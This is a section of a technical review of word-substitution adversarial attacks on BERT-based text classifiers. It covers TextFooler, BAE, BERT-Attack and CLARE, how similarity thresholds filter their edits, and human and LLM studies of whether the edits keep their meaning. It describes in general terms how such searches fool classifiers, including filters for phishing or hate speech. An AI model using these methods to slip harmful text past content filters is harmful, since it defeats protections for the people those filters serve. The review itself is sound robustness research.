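| superb | 30 | 15 | 1 | 2 |

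With these counts as vectors, the cosine is 0.97 for "good" and "bad" but 0.66 for "good" and "superb", mainly because people rarely write "very superb". A threshold of 0.9 would therefore accept "bad" as a replacement for "good" and reject "superb", which is closer in meaning. Neural encoders learn from far more contexts, but they also tend to give antonyms high similarity. *BERT-ATTACK* gives this as the reason for removing antonyms with a separate dictionary in sentiment tasks.

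Other contrasting words also share contexts. In an example from Li and colleagues, TextFooler changed the baseball headline "Padres Blank Dodgers 3 - 0" to "Dodger Blank Yanks 3 - 0". The topic is still sport, so the edit preserves the label, but the headline now reports a different game.

TextFooler's word vectors come from counter-fitting, a method that Mrkšić and colleagues introduced in 2016 to separate antonyms from synonyms. It starts with ordinary word vectors and lists of synonyms and antonyms, then moves listed synonyms closer together and listed antonyms further apart while limiting how far each word moves from its other neighbours. Jin and colleagues chose these vectors because they had the best results on SimLex-999, a test of how well a model measures word similarity.

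Counter-fitting solves only part of the problem. The lists can't include every pair of words that contrast in some sentence, and each word still has a single vector for all its senses. Morris and colleagues print ten randomly selected TextFooler attacks on film reviews. In one, "impossible" became "conceivable". In another, "hardly memorable" became "just memorable", and the classifier changed its prediction from negative to positive, arguably correctly. Both substitutes had passed a filter based on counter-fitted vectors.

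### The effect of length

A toy model shows why one threshold can be strict for a short text and loose for a long one. Suppose that a text's embedding is the mean of *n* word vectors, each of length 1 and at right angles to all the others. An edit replaces *k* of them with new vectors that are at right angles to everything else. The unchanged words contribute (*n* − *k*)/*n*² to the dot product of the two means, and each mean has length 1/√*n*, so

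$$\cos=\frac{(n-k)/n^2}{1/n}=\frac{n-k}{n}$$

Replacing one word gives a cosine similarity with the original of 0.80 in a five-word text and 0.98 in a fifty-word text. A threshold of 0.90 therefore rejects a single replacement in the short text but allows five in the long one. Any of the five replaced words could be the one that determines the correct label.

In the classification experiments of Jin and colleagues, average similarity also fell in a nearly straight line as TextFooler changed more words, and the share of changed words accounted for 94 percent of the variation. But similarity fell about twice as fast as in the toy model. When TextFooler attacked BERT on IMDB reviews, it changed 6.1 percent of the words. The toy model predicts a similarity of 0.94 for that share, but the actual figure was 0.86. TextFooler targets the words that matter most to the classifier, and these probably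 also matter more than average to the encoder. The close linear fit suggests that an average similarity adds little to a count of the changed words.

Inserting a word moves the toy embedding less than replacing one, because all the original words are still there. The cosine after one insertion is √(*n*/(*n* + 1)), or 0.91 for a text of five words. A threshold of 0.90 would reject "superb" as a replacement for "good" but allow "not" before it. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's experiments, the version of BAE that replaces words and then inserts more had higher USE similarity than the version that only replaces them. Yet on all three datasets they checked, annotators recognised the original sentiment less often after the insertions. On one dataset, they recognised it 79.3 percent of the time, compared with 84.3 percent without the insertions. Garg and Ramakrishnan conclude that USE does not adequately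 measure whether a text has kept its meaning.

With a 15-word window, one replacement gives 14/15, or 0.93, in any text long enough to fill the window. But the total number of edits allowed depends on which text the program uses for comparison. TextFooler and BAE's original code compare each new version with the one just before it, so in the toy model every comparison involves only one replacement and gives 0.93 again. With a threshold of 0.90, a program could replace every word of a fifty-word text, one at a time, and pass every check. TextAttack's version of BAE prevents this by always comparing with the original text.

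Real substitutes are seldom at right angles to the words they replace. If *c* is the cosine between a word and its substitute, one replacement gives a text cosine of

$$\cos=1-\frac{1-c}{n}$$

With the invented vectors for "good", "bad" and "superb", replacing "good" with "bad" in a 15-word window gives a similarity of 0.998, while replacing it with "superb" gives 0.978. Even BAE's effective threshold of 0.98 would keep "bad" and reject "superb". Raising the threshold further would only exclude more synonyms.

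### Setting thresholds by human judgement

Morris and colleagues asked people where the thresholds should be. They began by separating four kinds of constraint on an edit, with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" as the example:

- A constraint on meaning excludes "a winter's day".
- A constraint on grammar excludes "Shall I compares thee".
- A constraint on overlap limits how many characters may change, and so excludes heavy misspelling.
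- A constraint on suspicion excludes edits that a reader would notice, such as "Am I gonna compare thee", which is grammatical and keeps the meaning but doesn't sound like Shakespeare.

They then checked how well TextFooler and GeneticAttack met these constraints on film and business reviews. They took 100 successful edits by each program on each dataset and asked ten crowd workers per edit whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They required an average of at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

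Jin and colleagues had reported a much better result for TextFooler. Their judges rated edited film-review sentences as similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the originals, and the average was 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the later study by Morris and colleagues, workers rated TextFooler on the same dataset at 3.37 on a scale from 1 to 5, or 0.59 on the 0-to-1 scale. The two studies used different classifiers, but Morris and colleagues think the wording of the question matters, since people tend to call two texts similar when they share most of their words.

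The edits also broke the other constraints. Half of TextFooler's edits increased the number of errors that a grammar checker found. Workers shown a mixture of original and edited film reviews told them apart 69.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

To find a better word threshold, Morris and colleagues showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. They grouped the pairs by the cosine similarity of their counter-fitted vectors and chose a threshold of 0.9. With that threshold, they generated edits at five text thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ten ratings for each of 100 edits per text threshold. They chose a text threshold of 0.98, where the judges on average agreed that the meaning was the same.

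They compared the texts using a BERT encoder fine-tuned to judge similarity, rather than USE. On a standard benchmark, scores from a BERT model fine-tuned for this task correlated with human ratings at 0.865, compared with 0.782 for USE.

They built both thresholds and a grammar checker into a stricter version of TextFooler, and used it to attack BERT classifiers. They also removed one threshold at a time to see how much each contributed. The last four columns show attack success rates in percent:

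| Dataset | Meaning rating, original and strict | Original | Strict | Strict, no word threshold | Strict, no text threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41, 4.06 | 85.0 | 13.9 | 87.1 | 45.0 |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05, 3.94 | 93.2 | 5.3 | 74.6 | 22.9 |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37, 4.18 | 86.6 | 10.6 | 52.9 | 28.7 |
| SNLI | not rated | 94.5 | 7.2 | 69.8 | 31.2 |
| MNLI | not rated | 95.1 | 14.8 | 82.7 | 44.4 |

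The success rate fell by 71 to 88 points. The meaning ratings rose to about 4, although the Yelp reviews stayed slightly below the required average. People also found the stricter edits harder to spot, correctly identifying original and edited texts only 58.8 percent of the time.

Most of the fall in success rate came from the word threshold. Without it, the success rate on IMDB was as high as before, even though the text threshold of 0.98 and the grammar checker still applied. Text length may be part of the reason. Across the three review datasets, the success rate without the word threshold rises with average text length, from 52.9 percent at 20 words to 74.6 percent at about 150 and 87.1 percent at about 215. In the toy model, a text threshold of 0.98 allows no replacements in a text of 20 words, three in 150 and four in 215.

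The judges whose ratings were used to set the thresholds often disagreed. At the chosen text threshold, an average of 5.6 of the ten judges gave the most common answer. Individual edits can also change the meaning even when the average rating is 4, so a cosine above 0.98 doesn't guarantee that a particular edit preserves the meaning.

### What a threshold trades away

Stricter thresholds leave fewer texts with a damaging edit. Morris and colleagues ran both versions of TextFooler on 9,595 film-review sentences from a training set. The original version found a damaging edit for 7,382 sentences (77 percent), and the strict version found one for 825 (9 percent).

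Some of the remaining edits are trivial. For example, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" turned a negative prediction positive. This is a fault in the classifier, since the plural doesn't change the review's verdict. But a test made up of such edits shows little about how the classifier handles paraphrases that use quite different words.

Morris and colleagues conclude that language models are relatively robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. Their evidence supports this only for edits that pass the filter, because they measured the quality of the accepted edits but not how many good edits the filter rejected. Suppose a search finds 100 edits that change a classifier's prediction, and 40 of them preserve the meaning. A loose filter might accept 80 edits, including 38 of the good ones, so more than half of the reported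 failures would be false. A strict filter might accept 12, including 11 good ones, so nearly all of the reported failures would be real, but it would miss the other 29 good edits.

Training results are some further evidence that the loose thresholds admit bad edits. Morris and colleagues separately added film-review sentences edited by each version of TextFooler to BERT's training data. Those from the original version lowered BERT's accuracy on normal sentences, while those from the strict version raised it slightly. Edits that reverse a sentence's sentiment but keep its old label would lower accuracy in this way. However, the original version also contributed nine times as many examples, which may have affected accuracy too.

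CLARE's looser threshold of 0.7 excludes relatively little. When Li and colleagues removed the similarity filter, the success rate on news articles rose only from 79.1 to 82.4 percent, and average similarity fell from 0.76 to 0.70. When they instead removed the minimum probability for proposed words, the success rate rose to 95.7 percent and similarity fell to 0.61. The edits that CLARE accepted include changing "did not impact our service" to "did not enhance our service" in a restaurant review's comment about a new server. In another text, CLARE replaced "address" with "eliminate" in a statement about taking steps to deal with some issues.

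An adversarial search also makes the filter's mistakes more common in the results than among the proposals. A good sentiment classifier correctly changes its prediction when "good" becomes "bad", but if the filter accepts "bad", the search records a successful attack and stops. The search passes over harmless synonyms because they don't change the prediction. As the classifier improves, the filter's mistakes are therefore likely to make up a larger share of its recorded failures.

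No threshold can correct an encoder that places texts with different meanings close together. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) include this problem in what they call the embedding gap. They want to prove that a chatbot will always recognise when a user asks whether it is human. A language model rephrased one such question in their data, "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The new sentence no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If its embedding is close to the original's, a similarity filter will accept it, and a guarantee that covers all nearby embeddings will require the chatbot to give the wrong response. Casadio and colleagues therefore check generated sentences with human judges and a measure of word overlap as well as cosine similarity.

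Similarity thresholds don't transfer between encoders, because each encoder distributes text embeddings differently. Morris and colleagues chose 0.98 for their BERT encoder, but a cosine of 0.98 from USE or a newer encoder may indicate a different degree of similarity. A tester who changes the encoder has to collect new human ratings to set the threshold.

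## Do the edited texts keep their meaning?

A similarity threshold alone can't show that an edited text keeps its meaning, so researchers have asked people and, more recently, large language models to judge. For edits made with BERT and similar models, the share of texts judged acceptable ranges from about 1 percent to about 85 percent. The lowest figures come from the strictest questions, but the studies also checked different edits, which may explain part of the difference.

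### What the developers asked

Garg and Ramakrishnan took 100 texts from each of three review datasets, mixed them with edited versions that a BERT classifier had misclassified, and asked three annotators to label the sentiment of each text. The annotators agreed with the official label for 90 to 96 percent of the original texts and for 84 to 85 percent of those in which BAE had replaced words. They did not compare the edited texts with the originals. When BAE changed "Our server was great" to "Our server was decent", a positive label for the new review would have counted in BAE's favour, although "decent" is much weaker praise.

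The evaluation in *BERT-ATTACK* also used three annotators, with 100 original and 100 edited texts per task. On film reviews, the annotators' majority label was right for 91 percent of the originals and 85 percent of the edited texts. On MNLI, where the task is to decide how two sentences are related, accuracy fell from 90 to 70 percent. *BERT-ATTACK* explains that the two sentences in a pair share many words, so changing one of these words makes the relation harder to judge. It also says of its examples from both tasks that the edits "do not mislead human judges", which is hard to reconcile with the 20-point fall on MNLI.

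The annotators also gave each text a "semantic" score, which probably measures how much sense the text made by itself. The originals scored 3.9 and 4.1, apparently out of 5, and they would have got full marks if the annotators had been comparing each text with its original. The edited texts scored only 0.2 points lower.

CLARE's developers took 300 news texts that both CLARE and TextFooler had edited successfully, and showed crowd workers the two edited versions beside the original. Workers judged CLARE's version closer in meaning in 56 percent of responses and TextFooler's in 16 percent, and the rest were neutral. The preferred version could still be far from the original in meaning. The workers also sorted the texts by topic, and agreed with the official label for 68 percent of CLARE's versions. They agreed with it for only 71 percent of the originals, because topics such as business and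 technology overlap. Since workers disagreed with the labels so often on unedited texts, we can't learn much about the edits from the topic labels.

Later developers reported similar results for attacks on large language models. According to *TF-Attack* (2024), people recognised the sentiment of 93 percent of original film reviews and 87 percent of edited ones. The researchers removed data with large differences before averaging the ten crowd workers' answers, and some of those differences may have come from the edits that were hardest to judge. For *PromptRobust* (2023), five evaluators compared 100 edited prompts with the originals and accepted at least 85 percent as equivalent in meaning. This is a good result on a stricter question, but the edits included misspellings as well as word swaps, and the developers had tuned the word-swapping programs to stay close to the original meaning.

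### Judging one swap at a time

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked about individual words. They ran TextAttack's versions of four programs against BERT classifiers for news and business reviews. One of the four, PWWS, takes its substitutes from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. For each program they showed crowd workers 100 pairs of words without context and 100 swaps inside an 11-word window, with the changed word highlighted. Workers rated their agreement that the change preserves the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

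| Program | Source of substitutes | Average without context | Average in context | Swaps in context rated above 5 ("somewhat agree") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT, word visible | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | BERT, word masked | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

Context slightly raised the scores of the BERT-based programs, as expected, since BERT chose words to fit the context. BERT's substitutes still scored lowest. Context lowered the scores of PWWS the most, because many of the synonyms it chose belong to a different sense of the original word.

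BAE preserved meaning worst, although TextAttack's similarity filter is much stricter for BAE than for BERT-Attack. The stricter filter lowered BAE's success rate on news to 14 percent, compared with 79 percent for BERT-Attack, but the edits that passed were no closer in meaning to the original texts than BERT-Attack's.

An attack usually changes several words, and Hauser and colleagues count it as valid only if every change is. They estimate the share of valid attacks as

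$$P(\text{valid})\approx\sum_{i} p(i)\,q^{\,i}$$

where *p(i)* is the share of successful attacks that change *i* words and *q* is the share of single swaps that people accept. For TextFooler *q* is 0.24, so an attack with one change has a 24 percent chance of being valid, one with two changes has 6 percent, and one with three has 1 percent. Averaged over the actual numbers of changes, about 4 percent of TextFooler's successful attacks would be valid, under 2 percent of BERT-Attack's and about 1 percent of BAE's. This is the source of the paper's claim that 96 to 99 percent of the attacks do not preserve meaning.

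The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, but argue that the estimate is still generous, partly because people are probably less willing to accept a change when the sentence contains others. The estimate may also be too harsh, because some texts consist of words with close synonyms and others don't. Good swaps may therefore cluster in the same texts, in which case more attacks would consist entirely of good swaps. The ratings of single swaps are therefore better evidence than the 96 to 99 percent.

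In the same ratings, people more often accepted swaps with a higher cosine similarity, whether it was measured between word vectors or sentence embeddings. But they also accepted some swaps below the strict thresholds that Morris and colleagues chose, so a strict filter discards some good edits.

### Checking the proposals against WordNet

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked at the proposals from which an attack chooses. They took the words that TextFooler had replaced in news texts, obtained 30 candidates for each from three sources, and sorted the candidates with WordNet. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" is a synonym in the right sense, while "urge" is a synonym of "recommend" in another sense. The average list of 30 contained:

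| Type of candidate | BERT, word masked | BERT, word visible | Counter-fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym in the right sense | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Synonym in another sense | 0.36 | 0.58 | 1.01 |
| Another form of the same word | 0.57 | 1.19 | 1.55 |
| Antonym | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0 |
| None of these | 28.93 | 27.99 | 27.22 |

With the word masked, BERT proposed one synonym in the right sense for every 12 or 13 lists, and antonyms were almost as common. Leaving the word visible nearly doubled the number of good synonyms, but also raised the number of antonyms. (Chiang and Lee attribute the masked version to BERT-Attack and the visible one to BAE, which is the wrong way round.)

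No people took part in this check, and WordNet is a narrow standard. "Vehicle" is not a synonym of "car" in WordNet, but "the vehicle stopped" may be a good replacement for "the car stopped". In the lexical substitution experiments of Zhou and colleagues, BERT's first 50 proposals for a masked word included at least one human suggestion 79.5 percent of the time. Each list therefore had at least 0.8 good words on average, ten times Chiang and Lee's figure. The words and the length of the lists differ, but a gap this large suggests that the "none of these" row contains a fair number of usable substitutes. Chiang and Lee's printed examples confirm that it also contains many unrelated words.

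Chiang and Lee then tested whether the usual filters could find the good candidates. Cosine similarity between counter-fitted vectors separated right-sense synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, but separated right-sense from wrong-sense synonyms little better than chance. It was also higher for other forms of the same word than for true synonyms, which helps explain why strict thresholds produce edits such as "film" to "films". The sentence encoder gave about the same similarity whether the new words were synonyms or antonyms.

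### What 378 readers thought

The largest human study is *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023). They ran nine word-replacement programs from TextAttack on film and business reviews of up to 50 words, and 378 people answered a questionnaire about the successful edits. Each participant first saw five original and five edited texts, one at a time, judged the sentiment of each and guessed whether a computer had altered it. Later, each participant saw four edited texts next to their originals and rated whether the meaning was preserved, on a scale of 1 (no), 2 ("somehow"), 3 ("almost") and 4 (yes).

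| Texts | Sentiment label correct | Meaning preserved, 1 to 4 | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.7 | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.7 | 55.9% |
| All nine programs | 71.9% | 2.11 | 60.3% |

With two possible labels, 55 percent is close to chance. Edits from BAE and CLARE seemed less suspicious than TextFooler's but were much worse at preserving both the label and the meaning.

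Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people would put 28 percent of the edited texts in a different class. But participants also disagreed with the official label for 11 percent of the original texts, so the edits account for about 17 points. Changing more words made the meaning less clear and less well preserved, but the researchers did not find that it made the label less recognisable, perhaps because a single word can be enough to reverse a review.

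The 55 percent figure for BAE is far below the 84 to 85 percent in Garg and Ramakrishnan's own study, although participants judged sentiment in both. The software may explain part of the difference. Garg and Ramakrishnan describe a filter that removes antonyms in sentiment tasks, and their original code has a stricter similarity threshold than TextAttack's version. In one published example, TextAttack's version changed "a bad high school production" in a film review to "a great high school production". The reviews, classifiers and participants also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the software's effect.

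### Why the answers differ

TextFooler appears in four studies that compared edited texts with their originals, so it shows how much depends on the question. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the average ratings are:

| Study | What the judges assessed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Whether the two sentences are similar, ambiguous or dissimilar | 0.91 |
| Morris and colleagues | Whether the changes preserve the meaning of the text | 0.57 |
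| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Whether the edited text preserves the meaning of the original | 0.49 |
| Hauser and colleagues | Whether one highlighted change preserves the meaning of a fragment | 0.41 |

The texts and classifiers also varied, but the largest drop is between "similar" and "preserves the meaning", as Morris and colleagues would expect. "The match starts at seven" and "The match starts at nine" are similar sentences with different meanings.

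How the researchers present the texts also matters. Hauser and colleagues suggest that people who compare two long documents will ignore the details and so tend to agree that the documents are similar. Highlighting a single changed word could have the opposite effect, since a judge focused on it may reject a change that no reader of the full review would mind.

Agreement about the label is usually easier still. Both sentences about the match belong under sport. And when there are only two labels, even a ruined text has an even chance of getting the right one. Suppose an edit removes every trace of sentiment from 30 percent of reviews and leaves the others untouched. Judges who must choose between positive and negative will guess correctly for half of the ruined reviews, so they will give the right label for 85 percent of the whole set. (The order can reverse for an antonym in a review: "The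 food was good" and "The food was bad" are similar sentences with different labels.)

Some researchers treat agreement about a text's label as agreement about its meaning. In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) used a masked language model to change a word or two of a film-review sentence, without requiring it to keep the meaning. They were looking for a nearby sentence in which a synonym swap changes a classifier's prediction. In one case the model changed "production of grease" to "production of musicals", and swapping "bad" for "unhealthy" then changed the prediction. For 100 such cases, three annotators per sentence judged the sentiment before and after the synonym swap. The judged sentiment stayed the same for 85 percent of the original sentences and 71 percent of the sentences the model had edited.

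Zhang and colleagues call this measure semantic similarity and write that the 85 percent "maintain the same meaning". But "a bad production" and "an unhealthy production" can both be negative without meaning the same thing. The annotators also never compared the sentence containing "grease" with the one containing "musicals", so the percentages don't show whether that replacement preserved the meaning. The gap between 85 and 71 percent suggests that a synonym from a fixed list is less safe in the sentences the search selected.

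Nearly all of these studies examined edits that had already fooled a model, and adversarial searches favour edits that change the meaning. The results therefore probably understate how often BERT replacements keep the meaning when they are chosen without using the tested model.

### Two validation studies from 2026

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use large language models instead. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) compared GPT-4 with two human evaluators and found their judgments consistent enough to recommend GPT-4 as a judge. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) had people and models rate how well news titles kept their meaning after synonym swaps, and cautioned that models may have seen few such abnormal texts in training.

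Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of judge for *Brittlebench*, a Meta test of how large language models respond to small changes in a question. They count an edit as preserving the meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains the information needed to find it. They checked the four edits most likely to fail this standard: typing errors, deleted stop words, merged words and split words. GPT-5 judged 100 examples of each edit on each of six multiple-choice benchmarks (2,400 examples) and found that five had lost something essential, a preservation rate of about 99.8 percent.

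The failures involved short function words and other terms that connect quantities. Splitting or altering "greater than" can change the logic of a question, and deleting "of" or "to" can make a quantity ambiguous. For example, deleting "to" changes "the price rose to 20 dollars" into "the price rose 20 dollars". In most corpora, TF-IDF would rank "of" and "to" among the first words to delete.

Three experts separately judged 35 examples for each combination of edit and benchmark. They agreed with one another in 89.2 percent of cases and with GPT-5 in 94.0 percent. This suggests that the experts were stricter than GPT-5. If GPT-5 answered "preserved" almost every time but disagreed with the experts in 6 percent of cases, the experts must have answered "not preserved" in about 6 percent. Unless their examples were unusually difficult, the experts' preservation rate was closer to 94 percent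 than to 99.8. That is still high, but damage to 6 percent of the questions would matter in a test where accuracy falls by only a few points.

The closest thing in Brittlebench to replacing words with a masked language model is a set of paraphrases by GPT-4o. Three annotators rated the quality of the paraphrases on a five-point scale, and about 98 percent of their ratings were 4 or 5. Romanou and colleagues had mixed in some deliberately poor paraphrases so that the annotators would use the whole scale. The high ratings make it plausible that a large language model instructed to keep the meaning does so more reliably than BERT, which only fills gaps. GPT-4o also judged the paraphrases. Its scores matched the rounded human average 83.3 percent of the time, but the rank correlation was only 0.447, perhaps because nearly all the scores were high and so varied little.

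Tran reports a much lower figure for perturber, the IBM library of text edits. A judge model, Llama-3.3-70B, accepted 74 percent of the library's word-level edits as having the same meaning. The two results don't conflict, because the studies measured different things:

| | Brittlebench | perturber |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same correct answer, with the necessary information intact | Same meaning |
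| Edits | Typing errors, deleted stop words, merged and split words | These plus WordNet synonyms, confused words such as "their" and "there", and others |
| Judge | GPT-5, with experts for a smaller sample | Llama-3.3-70B |
| Material | 2,400 examples from six benchmarks | 313 pairs from six inputs, for all families of edits together |
| Preserved | 99.8% | 74% for the word-level family |

Dropping the stop words from "What is the capital of France" might leave "What capital France". The answer is still Paris, so the edit meets Brittlebench's standard. But a judge asked whether the two texts mean the same thing could reasonably hesitate.

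Six inputs are too few for a reliable rate, and Tran describes them as a check that the mechanism works. The judge accepted only 15 percent of the edits meant to change the content, compared with 67 percent on average for those meant to preserve it. But it also made at least one strange decision, when it called "What is the capital of France" the same as an edited question that begins "Why did the capital of France".

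Tran also compared the judge's ratings with the cosine similarity of embeddings and found a Spearman correlation of 0.57. Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no relation. Tran's conclusion that cosine similarity merely tracks the judge and adds nothing seems too strong, because a correlation of 0.57 means that one ranking accounts for about a third of the variation in the other (0.57² ≈ 0.32). The two measures will therefore often differ on a particular edit, so this result doesn't justify replacing the judge with a cosine threshold. The judge was also a model, so the correlation doesn't show how well either measure matches human opinion.

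Neither study covers replacement by a masked language model. The 99.8 percent figure in particular offers no reassurance about BERT's substitutes.

### Deletion loses information, replacement can add a falsehood

Deleting "on Monday" from the notice "The bridge closes on Monday" leaves a vaguer notice that is still true. If BERT replaces "Monday" with "Tuesday", the new notice is just as fluent and specific, but false.

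Deleting words isn't always safer than replacing them. Removing "not" from a true statement makes it false. Removing a descriptive detail from a statement that begins with "no" or "all" can also make it false, because the statement then claims more. For example, "No passenger with a ticket paid a fine" becomes "No passenger paid a fine". Deleting such a detail from an ordinary positive statement makes the claim weaker.

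A deletion is also often easier to notice than a fluent replacement, because it leaves a visible gap, and a reader or a model can respond by asking what the writer meant. When Dyrmishi and colleagues told participants exactly how many words had changed, the participants still found only 45 percent of BAE's changes. The researchers warn that their conclusions may not apply to deletion, and none of these studies had people judge deletions and BERT replacements of the same words in the same texts.

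A tester should interpret a changed output according to the type of edit. If a deletion removes information the model needs, the model should usually become less confident or ask for clarification. If a replacement changes the text's meaning, a different answer given with full confidence may be the ideal response.

### Is an unchanged answer enough?

Romanou and colleagues defend their standard by arguing that a user who makes a typing error expects the same answer, whatever the error does inside the model. The argument is stronger for a classifier, because its output is a label. If people agree that the edited text has the same correct label as before, a wrong prediction is a mistake whether or not the meaning changed. Editing "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies" changes the claim, but if neither sentence is consistent with "All of the rooms have balconies", a model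 should give the same answer for both. Requiring the same meaning would also exclude useful tests, such as swapping the names of countries in a tweet.

If a tester measures confidence, an edit has to keep more than the text's correct label. A classifier should be less sure that a review is positive after "great" becomes "decent", so that drop in confidence isn't a sign of weakness. An edit also has to keep the meaning if the tester wants to show that a model gives different answers to two ways of saying the same thing. Ratings by Hauser and colleagues and by Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that most successful BERT-based attacks don't keep it.

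In security applications, readers must also still take the edited text as intended. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that a disguised phishing message or piece of hate speech achieves nothing otherwise. An edit that gets such a message past a filter by making it harmless is not a successful attack.

For classification with fixed labels, there is a better case for requiring edits to preserve the label than the full meaning, as long as people can give the label from the edited text alone. This advantage shrinks as the output becomes more detailed. In contract summarisation, for example, changing a deadline from "Monday" to "Tuesday" changes the correct summary, so an edit that preserves the correct summary must also preserve nearly all of the meaning.

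## What do the replacements show about fine-tuned classifiers?

In 2020, the BAE, BERT-Attack and CLARE papers reported that small edits could make fine-tuned BERT classifiers fail on texts they had classified correctly, often on more than three quarters of them. Those figures are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the same kinds of search to test newer classifiers and defences, and they still disagree about what a high success rate proves.

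### The results from 2020

Three datasets allow some comparison: business reviews from Yelp, film reviews from IMDB and news texts on four topics from AG News. The target was always a fine-tuned BERT, and all figures except those in the last column are percentages:

| Dataset | Program | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate | Words changed | Runs of the classifier per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
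| Yelp | BERT-Attack | 95.6 | 5.1 | 95 | 4.1 | 273 |
| Yelp | BAE, replacing | 95.0 | 31.0 | 67 | – | – |
| Yelp | BAE, replacing and inserting | 95.0 | 12.0 | 87 | – | – |
| Yelp | CLARE | 95.9 | 19 | 80 | 10.3 | – |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 90.9 | 11.4 | 87 | 4.4 | 454 |
| IMDB | BAE, replacing | 85.0 | 46.0 | 46 | – | – |
| IMDB | BAE, replacing and inserting | 85.0 | 16.0 | 81 | – | – |
| AG News | BERT-Attack | 94.2 | 10.6 | 89 | 15.4 | 213 |
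| AG News | CLARE | 95.0 | 20 | 79 | 6.1 | – |

The success rates for BAE and BERT-Attack are calculated from the accuracies before and after the attack, and CLARE's accuracy after the attack is calculated from its success rate. A dash marks a figure missing from the paper's main results.

The settings differ too much to rank the programs, though BERT-Attack looks the strongest. Garg and Ramakrishnan report only whole percentages for Yelp and IMDB, which suggests test sets of about 100 texts and a margin of error of up to 10 points. Li and colleagues used texts of at most 100 words, while the Yelp reviews in *BERT-ATTACK* average 157 words. When Li and colleagues ran BERT-Attack on their own texts with CLARE's similarity filter, its success rate was 72 percent on Yelp and 63 percent on AG News, lower than CLARE's on both.

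The same program can therefore have very different success rates on the same dataset. BERT-Attack's success rate against BERT on AG News is 89 percent in the original paper and 63 percent in the test by Li and colleagues. Using TextAttack's version of the program, Hauser and colleagues got 79 percent, and Zeng, Xu and colleagues got 83 percent in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (2023). Li and colleagues kept punctuation in their texts because they had found that classifiers are easier to fool without it.

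BERT's substitutes were not always better than a synonym list. Against BERT classifiers, TextFooler, which uses such a list, lowered accuracy to 27 percent on Yelp and 32 percent on IMDB, further than the version of BAE that only replaces words. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that BERT is a poor source of substitutes for fooling another BERT because the two networks start with the same parameters. Li and colleagues suspect the same, but their test gives little support for this explanation. CLARE succeeded on 78.4 percent of news texts with BERT's substitutes and 79.1 percent with those of a small RoBERTa, although it had to change more words with BERT.

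### What a success rate of 95 percent means

Because a search tries many edits per text, a success rate of 95 percent doesn't mean that an ordinary rewording has a 95 percent chance of causing an error. The number of runs gives an idea of the difference. BERT-Attack ran the classifier 273 times per Yelp review on average. Ranking the words takes about 158 of these runs, which leaves about 115 for trying substitutes. If each substitute had the same independent chance *q* of causing an error, then

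$$1-(1-q)^{115}=0.947,\qquad q\approx 0.025$$

A classifier that withstands 97 or 98 of every 100 substitutes could therefore still be fooled on 95 percent of reviews. The 95 percent figure is not an estimate of the true rate, because the search keeps the most damaging substitutes and adds more.

Hauser and colleagues give better evidence on edits chosen without a search. They made eight copies of each text, randomly replaced 40 percent of the words in each copy, excluding stop words, and added up the classifier's scores for the eight copies. Substitutes only needed a word similarity above 0.5, so many were poor synonyms. An ordinary BERT's accuracy fell from 94.6 to 87.9 percent on AG News and from 97.3 to 94.5 percent on Yelp. Accuracy on single copies was probably lower, since adding up the scores can hide errors. The losses are still small compared with those in the table, even though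 these edits changed far more words than BERT-Attack did.

The search also tailors its edits to one model. *BERT-ATTACK* tests whether texts edited to fool one classifier also fool another. The smaller BERT got only 11 percent of the IMDB film reviews right after the attack, but the larger BERT got 86 percent right on reviews edited to fool the smaller one. On MNLI sentence pairs edited in the same way, the larger BERT got only 43 percent right. So the failures on film reviews were mostly specific to one classifier, while both classifiers often failed on the same sentence pairs.

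### Rare words

Hauser and colleagues argue that BERT is more robust than the success rates suggest, partly because the programs insert words that the classifier rarely met in fine-tuning. They counted how often the original words and their substitutes occurred in the training data. The medians were:

| Program | AG News, original words | AG News, substitutes | Yelp, original words | Yelp, substitutes |
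|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 736 | 18 | 4,240 | 19 |
| PWWS | 889 | 24 | 5,715 | 13 |
| BAE | 617 | 4 | 4,601 | 44 |
| BERT-Attack | 585 | 344 | 4,521 | 3,398 |

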